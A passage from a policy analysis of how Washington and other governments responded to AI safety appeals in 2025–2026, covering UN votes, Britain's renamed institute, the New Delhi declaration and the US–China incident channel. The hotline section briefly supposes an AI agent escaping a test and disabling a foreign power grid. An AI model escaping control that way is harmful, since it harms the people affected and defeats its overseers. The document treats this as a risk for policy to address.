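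None of the three proposals is law. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican supporter. The executive does not speak for all of Washington, but its critics are far from able to overrule it. Their proposals would also have an American agency supervise AI companies, without requiring a treaty or UN involvement.

### Did the new framing cause the cold reception?

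The extinction statement of May 2023 seems to have been far more successful than later appeals. Within about five months, Biden had signed his executive order on AI and 28 countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The appeals of 2025 and 2026 may have failed because the Trump administration had abandoned the global AI safety framing.

The timing fits, since Vance's speech and the AI Action Plan came before all the later appeals. But the statement may deserve less credit than the timing suggests. Two months after it appeared, the American representative at the Security Council did not mention extinction. Biden's officials were also responding to much more than one sentence about survival. For example, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), published as the Bletchley summit opened, includes a virtual hackathon to build AI that detects and blocks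 unwanted robocalls.

The demand for a prohibition is more comparable to another appeal from 2023, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published that March. The letter called for a pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It drew more than 33,700 signatures, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, but Biden did not impose a pause.

| Appeal | Main request | Response in Washington |
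|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Pause work on AI more powerful than GPT-4 | No pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration followed |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Enforceable international bans by the end of 2026 | No known official reply |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition until safe and publicly supported | No known official reply; some conservatives signed |
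| Amodei's call, September 2026 | Slower development and outside evaluators | Trump called the threat a hoax |
| Security Council, September 2026 | Common tests, incident reports, a ban on AI-made bioweapons | Kratsios rejected new global structures |

Far-reaching requests fared badly under both presidents. A Democratic White House would probably also have declined to prohibit superintelligence in 2025, though it might have given a polite reply. The lack of response to the October statement is therefore weak evidence that the change of framing mattered.

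Vagueness is another possible explanation, at least for the red lines campaign. Its organisers say they do not endorse any specific red lines and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They offer examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but a government could not have signed anything on the basis of their text. They could have been more precise, since IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from an earlier dialogue among scientists from China and the West, had already proposed a list, beginning with AI systems copying or improving themselves.

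The vaguest appeal in the table, the extinction statement, had the warmest reception, and the most detailed requests, those of September 2026, met the most explicit refusal. A vague text is easy to welcome because it lets a president agree that the danger is serious and decide later what to do about it. Vagueness therefore can't explain why Washington stopped welcoming these appeals, though it may explain why nothing binding came of them.

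Industry influence looks like a stronger explanation for 2025. *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) traces Trump's alliance with the industry to a group of podcasting venture capitalists, including Sacks, who became his AI adviser. Fortune (2025) described the plan's launch as a victory lap for "accelerationists" and named Sacks, Kratsios and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as their leaders.

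The leading AI developers did not control White House policy, at least by September 2026. Altman, Amodei and Musk all asked for a slower pace that month, but instead of softening, Trump threatened Amodei. The industry also includes investors and chipmakers, though, and Huang still agreed with the president. Huang was on the guest list for Trump's state dinner with Xi, although so was Altman.

Trump gave competition as a reason, telling the General Assembly that America was "leading now over China by a lot" and would stay ahead. The rivalry also affected how each side explained its critics. In an article summarised by Hendrix, Elisabeth Siegel of the Oxford China Policy Lab pointed out that Trump had called opposition to data centres a Chinese psychological operation, and that Chinese state media had said the same of American calls for AI safety. She thought both accusations arose because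 nobody can independently verify what AI companies claim. Amodei's second proposal to the Council addressed that problem.

But the rivalry is older than the Bletchley Declaration, so it cannot explain the change by itself. If the American lead is as large as Trump said, Washington also has more room to take precautions.

The response to the most modest requests, those for common tests of dangerous AI, is the best evidence that the change of framing mattered. In 2024 the United States led the network of safety institutes, which was meant to develop such tests. In 2026, when the evidence of danger was much stronger, American companies asked for common tests, and the White House's representative, Kratsios, answered with a warning about global governance. American technical staff still belonged to the renamed network, so Kratsios was mainly refusing to give such work a larger international role.

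Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of framing. The officials who rejected the global safety framing in 2025 were largely the same people who turned down the requests in 2026, and their distrust of the UN and their wish to beat China could have produced both decisions. In that case, the Paris speech and the AI Action Plan were early signs of how these officials would respond to later appeals, which might have failed even without Vance's remark about "hand-wringing".

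The rejection gave officials answers they could reuse. Kratsios's refusal in 2026 repeated the main point of his speech a year earlier, and Sacks's charge against Amodei repeated the one Vance had made against incumbents. Having such answers makes it easier to dismiss an appeal without examining its evidence, and in September 2026 there was much more evidence to examine.

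## Did other governments follow the United States or go on without it?

Few governments adopted the whole American position. Britain and some of Washington's technology partners adopted parts of its vocabulary. In New Delhi in February 2026, nearly ninety countries and organisations, including the United States, agreed on a non-binding text. At the UN, most countries went ahead with the expert panel and the yearly meeting on AI that American officials opposed. A government could combine these responses, as Britain roughly did when it dropped the word "safety", signed a vague declaration and backed a UN panel, all within about a year.

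### Britain changes a name

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said it wanted the institute to concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

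Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. If so, the most informative part of the announcement was the sentence about bias and speech, which responded to the complaint about censorship that Vance had just made and Lutnick would repeat in June. Britain dropped the part of "safety" that most annoyed the Trump administration and kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks that Washington also wanted.

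The government never said that it was trying to please the Americans, and the timing doesn't show whether it was. Officials had probably decided before Vance spoke, because they could hardly have planned a new name and a joint team with another ministry in three days. But Trump had been in office for more than three weeks by then, and his supporters' dislike of the old vocabulary was well known.

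The institute kept studying loss of control, although "security" usually means protection against an attacker and so suits misuse better. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, with Canada's institute among its partners. Lutnick told CAISI to fight foreign regulation, but Kyle gave his institute no such instruction.

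Britain also still wanted common international rules for AI, though it had changed its terminology. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards.

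### Opportunity and chips

American officials also spread their vocabulary more directly, through trade. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries working together to secure the minerals, chips and other supplies that AI depends on. At the group's summit in June 2026, partner governments joined a Declaration on AI Opportunity, using the word "opportunity" that Vance had contrasted with "safety" in Paris.

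Pax Silica is the clearest case of other governments signing the American wording. But countries join a supply group because they want chips and investment, so their signatures are weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. South Korea and Australia, both early members, had endorsed a statement welcoming the UN's Scientific Panel only four months before the summit.

Argentina came closer to adopting the American reasoning as well as the words. President Javier Milei told the General Assembly in September 2026 that state control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate in advance, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. Limited liability leaves people harmed by an agent's mistakes to bear part of the cost, and that summer's break-ins had already harmed people.

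### A text that nearly everyone could sign

India hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and added that the administration had said so many times. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he welcomed the summit's change of name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" as a positive development. He complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", which he wanted to replace with hope.

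Five months after attacking "so-called existential risk" at the Security Council, Kratsios attacked safety as a policy aim in New Delhi. He said a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects incumbents, holds back competition and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". Vance had already made the point about incumbents, but the appeal to developing countries was new and suited an Indian audience. Kratsios also repeated his claim that measures taken in the name of safety make tyranny more likely.

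His argument about developing countries has some merit, since expensive tests burden small companies most. But few of the rules under discussion would have affected a company in Nairobi, because they applied to developers of frontier models, nearly all of whom are American or Chinese. Poorer countries were left out of the AI economy mostly because they were short of chips, electricity and money.

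On the same day, António Guterres told the summit that the UN's new panel of 40 experts aimed to "make human control a technical reality". Kratsios described the same panel as part of an atmosphere of fear.

The organisers released the leaders' declaration the next day. The United States, China and Britain all signed it. The declaration called for all of humanity to share in the benefits of AI. It covered skills, access to computing power, science, energy use and trustworthy AI, and welcomed several voluntary projects, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. It addressed danger only briefly, recognising that the security of AI systems matters and pointing to technical solutions and voluntary measures by industry.

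At Bletchley Park, governments had warned of catastrophic harm and of "unintended issues of control". The New Delhi text had roughly three times as many signatories but less content, and it described humanity mainly as the party that should benefit from AI, much as China's plan of July 2025 had.

It is harder to say who weakened the declaration's language. The Paris text was also non-binding, but the United States refused to sign it, apparently because of its wording on multilateralism and inclusion. India may have chosen milder language to get the United States to sign. It also had its own reasons to talk about access instead of catastrophe, as Modi had shown in Paris, and it joined Pax Silica during the summit. Either way, the United States signed a day after Kratsios's speech "totally" rejecting global governance, which suggests that the administration would accept a text that China also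 signed, as long as it contained no commitments.

### A panel appointed by 117 votes to 2

Eight days before Kratsios spoke in New Delhi, the UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel. The Assembly would normally have done this without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. The appointments passed with 117 votes in favour and 2 abstentions, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

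According to the United Nations, the American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel only writes reports and has no power to regulate or stifle technologies.

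Neither of the two abstentions shows support for the American position. Ukraine supported the Panel itself but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The published summary gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, which could mean anything from sympathy with the United States to having no delegate in the room.

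Several delegations regretted that there was a vote, including Mexico and Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries, including Canada, Norway, Israel and South Korea. Britain asked the experts to publish rules for how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. A sceptical government could have made the same request, and it would have done more than a "no" vote to keep the Panel from drifting into advocacy.

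The United States supported the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025, joined only by Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation feared "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". It also opposed a new text on the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command systems, which received 118 votes in favor and 9 against (United Nations, 2025).

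The United States and Russia voted the same way on military AI for different reasons. Russia preferred older disarmament forums, while the United States did not want global control in any forum. Votes are therefore a poor guide to which governments agree, as a vote in November 2026 showed again.

### Geneva and the General Assembly

The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Roberto Viola of the European Commission described it as the first time all UN members had met specifically to discuss AI governance (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). In June, the EU had told the Panel's leaders that it looked forward to their first report (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2026).

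The Dialogue's chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), child protection stood out among the recurring subjects. Harm to children is a very different concern from loss of control over AI, but governments with widely differing politics can agree that it is a danger, and even some Republican governors in the United States were acting on it.

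According to the Center, a research institute at New York University, the Dialogue is legitimate because every country takes part on formally equal terms, but those terms also push it towards positions that nobody objects to. The American absence makes agreement easier to reach, but less useful because most of the leading developers are American. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a harder test because its chairs are supposed to find common understandings on priorities.

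When world leaders met in New York in September 2026, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Days before the meeting, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Kratsios had grouped much the same three subjects a year earlier in order to dismiss them.

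The count measures attention to AI and is weak evidence of agreement. Trump's speech also mentioned AI, without calling for any global rules. The comparison also makes the UN look better than it should, because four years earlier was September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A smaller group went further than the Dialogue. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asked for tests before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of whether the world needs a new international institution. The Norwegian government said that 22 leaders supported it at the start. President Erdoğan of Turkey wanted a UN convention on AI, which he called "long overdue". Some governments therefore still officially supported managing the most capable models together after Washington had abandoned the idea. Most of them had no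 frontier developers to regulate, so the position was easy for them to take but hard to carry out.

### How to read 79 to 57

In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted on a Russian draft about the Panel and the Dialogue. The result was 79 in favour and 57 against, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release summarised in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and other Russian reports give 42 abstentions, but the UN's own count is more authoritative. The press release is dated 25 November, but it was still the 24th in New York when Russian outlets reported the result.

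At first sight the American view had gained 55 supporters since February. That reading is wrong.

Russia, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the 13-paragraph draft, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Moscow daily Коммерсантъ. The draft excluded military AI and called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The sponsors wanted to review the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue and confirm members' support for both, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. They also affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI and asked for technology transfer, linguistic diversity and "digital sovereignty".

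Governments could support the Panel and still object to this text. On the European Union's behalf, Ireland complained that the draft did not keep to an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted no.

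If all 27 EU members voted no, as Ireland's statement suggests, they and the nine other countries named here, including the United States, cast 36 of the 57 votes. Of these 36 countries, only the United States and Paraguay had voted against the Panel in February. Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland had joined the EU in welcoming it.

The United States objected more narrowly than usual, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It was probably referring to open-source software, since РАПСИ lists excessive attention to it among the complaints that Russia tried to address during the negotiations. The AI Action Plan also promotes open models, but American ones.

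Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, offered a different explanation. He said some states had opposed prioritizing help for developing countries and expressing concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and states. He may be partly right, because rich countries often resist language on technology transfer. But he was describing his opponents' motives, and they gave other reasons. With Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine in its fifth year, Europeans also had little wish to let Russia lead on the UN's AI bodies.

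The supporters were no more united. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue, a concern similar to the Europeans'. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the 2027 Dialogue. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

| Recorded vote | Result | Others known to have voted no with the United States |
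|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | 118 to 9 | Eight countries |
| Appointing the Scientific Panel, February 2026 | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Paraguay |
| Russian draft on AI governance, November 2026 | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions | Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Paraguay and others |
| International trade and development, November 2026 | 134 to 3, with 47 abstentions | Argentina and Israel |

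The vote on trade, held in the same committee as the vote on the Russian draft, had nothing to do with AI, but it helps explain the other American votes. The United States again argued that the General Assembly was the wrong place, this time for matters that it said belonged in bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Twelve of the committee's 13 texts that session went to a recorded vote. Some of the apparent American hostility to AI governance therefore reflects a broader hostility to the General Assembly.

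### Access before extinction

Developing countries formed the largest group that neither followed the United States nor returned to the global AI safety framing. In September 2026, many of their leaders talked far more about who would own AI and who would write its rules than about whether it might kill everyone.

Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh did not want "today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide", and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, made almost the same point. She supported the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund to build up poorer countries' abilities, and told the Assembly that AI infrastructure depends on minerals such as cobalt, which comes mainly from her country. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also cited Africa's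 minerals in arguing that the continent should have a say in the rules.

Jahangir and Hendrix, two journalists at Tech Policy Press, selected these quotations, which cover only 11 governments, some of them rich. The quotations are consistent with what blocs said elsewhere. In February, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, had asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries fair inclusion. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

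Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If the leading companies slowed down together under rules they had helped to write, they would keep the models they already had, and countries without such models might be unable to get them. The objection resembles Vance's point about incumbents, but it concerns rich countries rather than large companies. An agreement could address it, for example by limiting only the most capable systems and sharing the benefits of the rest, but the one-sentence appeals of 2023 and 2025 don't include such terms.

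Some other governments were receptive to what Kratsios had said in New Delhi about fear and development. Nigeria came closest to his position. Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". He acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war, but put more weight on health, education and farming. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and strategies.

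The American position had limited appeal to these governments because most of them also wanted things that Washington opposed. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all. Kratsios offered developing countries American products and partnerships, but they were asking for a share in the decisions, usually at the UN, and for technology they could eventually make themselves.

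A government can put access first without denying the danger. If it builds no frontier models, it can do little on its own to prevent human extinction, but it can bargain for computing power, training and a vote. Its citizens are also more likely to notice the lack of a clinic now than the risk of a runaway model in the future. But if an AI system did escape human control, people in Dhaka and Kinshasa would be as exposed as anyone and have fewer means of defending themselves. Their governments therefore have a strong interest in how Washington tests its models, but little influence over it.

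### What had begun before Paris

Kratsios presented the summits' move from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" as progress towards the American view. But South Korea and Britain had dropped "Safety" from the title in May 2024, when they called their meeting the AI Seoul Summit. That July, while Biden was still president, France's envoy was already defending a change in the summits' subject.

The emphasis on access also began before Trump's return. When the United States introduced its own AI resolution in March 2024, its ambassador asked countries to commit to "closing the digital gap within and between nations", according to UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Panel and the Global Dialogue were also promised in 2024, so the countries that went ahead with them in 2026 were carrying out an existing plan rather than responding to Vance.

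Britain is a mixed case. Its government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, and had already made economic growth its main theme. This weakens the claim that Britain took the word "opportunity" from the United States, but it does not explain why the institute's new remit singled out bias and free speech, two subjects on which the new American administration was unusually sensitive.

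Some American wording stayed in use after the United States stopped supporting it. On 31 August 2026 the General Assembly adopted a proposal from Tajikistan to make 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, starting in 2027, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026). The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from the American resolution of 2024.

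Fewer changes can be traced to the United States. American officials created the Declaration on AI Opportunity and asked for the recorded vote on the Panel. They also stopped sponsoring broad AI resolutions like the one that more than 120 countries had backed in March 2024. Other governments can lead instead, as China did with its own resolution in July 2024, but Russia's attempt in November 2026 won support from fewer than half the members that took part.

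## Can a government reject global governance of AI and still cooperate on its dangers?

While American diplomats opposed the UN's work on AI, Trump offered to lead an international effort against biological weapons and agreed to exchange warnings about AI incidents with China. These positions are compatible, because a government can reject global governance of AI and still warn other countries about dangers. But it matters which kinds of cooperation the administration accepts, and how much they can do about a danger that crosses borders.

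### An AI system to catch bioweapons

On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that "reckless experiments overseas" had caused the COVID pandemic. Scientists still dispute this. He said many countries were continuing dangerous research on man-made pathogens, and announced that his administration would "lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention" by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He hoped the UN could play "a constructive role".

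The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, and nearly 190 countries belong to it. But it has no inspectors, and a country that suspects another of cheating can complain only to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after it joined. In the 1990s the members negotiated a system of inspections, but President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and might expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

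AI could help by searching satellite images, scientific papers and equipment purchases for signs of a hidden weapons programme. It could not replace inspectors, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and real violators are rare. Suppose 10,000 laboratories could produce dangerous pathogens and five secretly work on weapons. A system that flags 90 percent of those five and 2 percent of the rest would pick out four or five weapons laboratories and about 200 harmless ones. Inspectors would have to visit them all, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that.

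Trump did not say who would run the system, what data countries would have to supply, or who would follow up on its alarms. It is unclear how far his officials have taken the idea since. The subject came up again at the Security Council in September 2026. Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, but Kratsios rejected the companies' requests.

Trump's proposal and Kratsios's speech the next day can be reconciled, because Trump wanted to use AI to enforce a rule about pathogens, while Kratsios rejected international rules about AI itself. A working verification system would still be global governance in the ordinary sense, since it would check nearly every country's compliance with a binding treaty. The administration was therefore willing, at least in a speech, to accept international monitoring of laboratories, provided that the United States led the work and American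 AI companies were not inspected.

### Two texts about one agreement

Cooperation with China went further. Biden's officials had held one round of AI talks with Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing two years later, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session that September as part of trade talks, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed the session in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) but gave no details of the discussion.

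On 25 September, two days after Kratsios warned the Security Council about drift, the White House announced a permanent dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese government published its own version the next day. The politics had not looked promising. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and that Chinese state-backed media had called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help America.

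| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | Established | Agreed to establish |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The texts otherwise match closely, and neither limits what anyone may build. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". If they did, the Chinese government broke the agreement within a day.

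The difference is probably harmless as long as both governments read "SI" as AI in general. But an official who read it in its usual sense, as AI far beyond human ability, might conclude that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a foreign network was not an "SI incident" and didn't have to be reported.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what a country should do when it receives a warning. The definition of an "SI control incident" that American agencies published in October suits a company's own records but is too broad for a channel between two governments. It would produce so many alerts that staff might overlook the serious ones.

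### Did the November round take place?

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, led the American side. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected both sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump, when he agreed to the alert system in September, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

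Bessent said that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen on 19 November, would advance the dialogue. The two leaders discussed AI there, and in the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention a round of the dialogue or the incident channel. Two days before the meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the round. Officials may have met quietly, or the leaders' conversation may have counted as the round, but neither government is known to have confirmed either possibility.

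Bessent reported the clearest result the following day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers more decisions than Biden's 2024 agreement with Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it may leave humans less control over each one. Under the 2024 agreement humans were to make the decision, whereas an officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is also "involved". Xinhua reported Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement on military decisions.

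BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Nothing in the Chinese account supports this, and BigGo, which mainly aggregates financial news, does not say what the guardrails are. It also reports that Washington tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that those disputes remained unresolved afterwards.

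### "We have to watch it"

Trump also spoke about AI that day to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders meeting in the same city. "It's super intelligence, but we have to watch it," he said. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", which needed very careful management. He then said the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

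Two months earlier he had called the existential threat a hoax. He did not retract that claim in Shenzhen, and "bad elements" could mean anything from deepfakes to runaway agents. But he said twice that people had to be careful, which is hard to reconcile with his September remark that the only safeguard AI needed was an intelligent president.

Taken literally, "anything to control" SI would also rule out national laws and much of what his own administration does, such as restricting chip exports. The word "globalist" is a better guide to what he meant. He had used it at the General Assembly to reject international control of AI, and that same week he hosted Xi and agreed to the incident channel, so in practice an arrangement between two presidents did not count as globalist.

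### What the administration accepts

Three distinctions might explain which forms of cooperation Washington accepts: whether an arrangement is between two countries or open to all, whether it involves exchanging information or accepting limits, and whether it addresses a specific misuse, such as bioweapons, or loss of control. The table applies these distinctions to seven cases.

| Arrangement | Open to | What it asks of governments | Danger | American position |
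|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI checks on the bioweapons treaty, 2025 | Nearly every country | Accept checks on an existing ban | Named misuse | Proposed it |
| UN Scientific Panel | Every country | Read its reports | Any civilian risk | Voted against it |
| UN Global Dialogue | Every country | Talk | Any civilian risk | Opposed it |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 signatories | Join voluntary projects | Little named | Signed |
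| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Two countries | Talk and send warnings | Serious incidents | Agreed |
| Companies' requests to the UN, September 2026 | Every country | Share tests and warnings, ban AI-made bioweapons | Misuse and loss of control | Refused new global structures |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Two countries | Accept a limit, apparently unwritten | Military use | Agreed, according to Bessent |

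The difference between supplying information and setting limits explains little about which arrangements the United States accepts. It voted against the Panel, which only supplies information, but Trump accepted a vague limit in the understanding about military decisions.

The kind of danger also does not explain when the administration cooperates and when it refuses. An incident channel is useful mainly for events that a government did not intend, such as a model escaping from a test. So the administration agreed to discuss with China something close to loss of control in the same week that it refused to build global structures for it.

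The number of countries involved fits the pattern better, with two exceptions. The New Delhi declaration had many signatories, but it created no permanent body and called for nothing the United States did not want to do. The bioweapons proposal was meant for nearly every country, but the United States would have led it. None of the accepted arrangements gives an outside body a continuing say over American AI. Washington can end its talks with China or refuse any proposal made in them, but at the UN it can be outvoted, as it was over the Panel, even if the result does not bind it.

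This is only a pattern in seven cases, and the officials involved have never stated it as a rule. Their dislike of the General Assembly over other subjects, such as trade, would produce some of the same results.

### The case for a hotline

Supporters of the channel usually compare it to the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the two governments had come close to nuclear war while their messages travelled by telegram. The Soviet ambassador, quoted in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, recalled handing urgent messages to a courier and praying he would not stop "to chat on the way with some girl". Leaders later used the hotline during the Six Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

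An AI incident could cause a similar misunderstanding. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and disabled part of a Chinese power grid, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers. Without a warning, they might well conclude that the US military was behind it. Christopher LaRoche fears this kind of error and argues, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries still need shared criteria for when to send a warning and how to respond.

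A warning also has to be believable. A government would say that its model had caused the harm unintentionally whether the incident was an accident or a deliberate attack. The sender would need to support that claim with evidence, such as records of what the agent did, and those records could reveal how the model works or where American networks are weak. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Such exchanges would also give each side practice in judging the other's reports before an emergency.

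The proposal *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* deliberately adopts the agreement's apparent weaknesses. It recommends limiting the channel to two countries because they lead in frontier AI and a small group has fewer political agendas to reconcile. It also recommends that the channel be voluntary, carry only technical information about incidents, and impose no enforceable commitments, and that officials use it regularly so that it still works in a crisis. On this view, asking for limits now would probably prevent the two countries from getting either limits or a channel.

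History offers some support. Less than two months after they agreed on the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than a hundred other countries eventually joined. But diplomats had worked on a test ban for years, and both leaders wanted one after the Cuban crisis, so the hotline did not produce the treaty. Trump has shown no comparable wish for limits on AI.

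China's record with hotlines is also poor. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, points out that Beijing has agreed to several crisis links with Washington but rarely uses them in a crisis. In August 2022, for example, China cancelled several military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Either government might also suspend the AI dialogue, particularly during a dispute over tariffs or chips, since the dialogue grew out of trade talks.

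There is little evidence that hotlines prevent wars. *Call Me Maybe? Hotlines and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a short study on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that the theory behind hotlines is clear but their effectiveness is highly uncertain, because wars are rare and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. The AI channel still seems worth having because it costs little, though there is no strong reason to expect much from it. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship.

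### Who would not get the call

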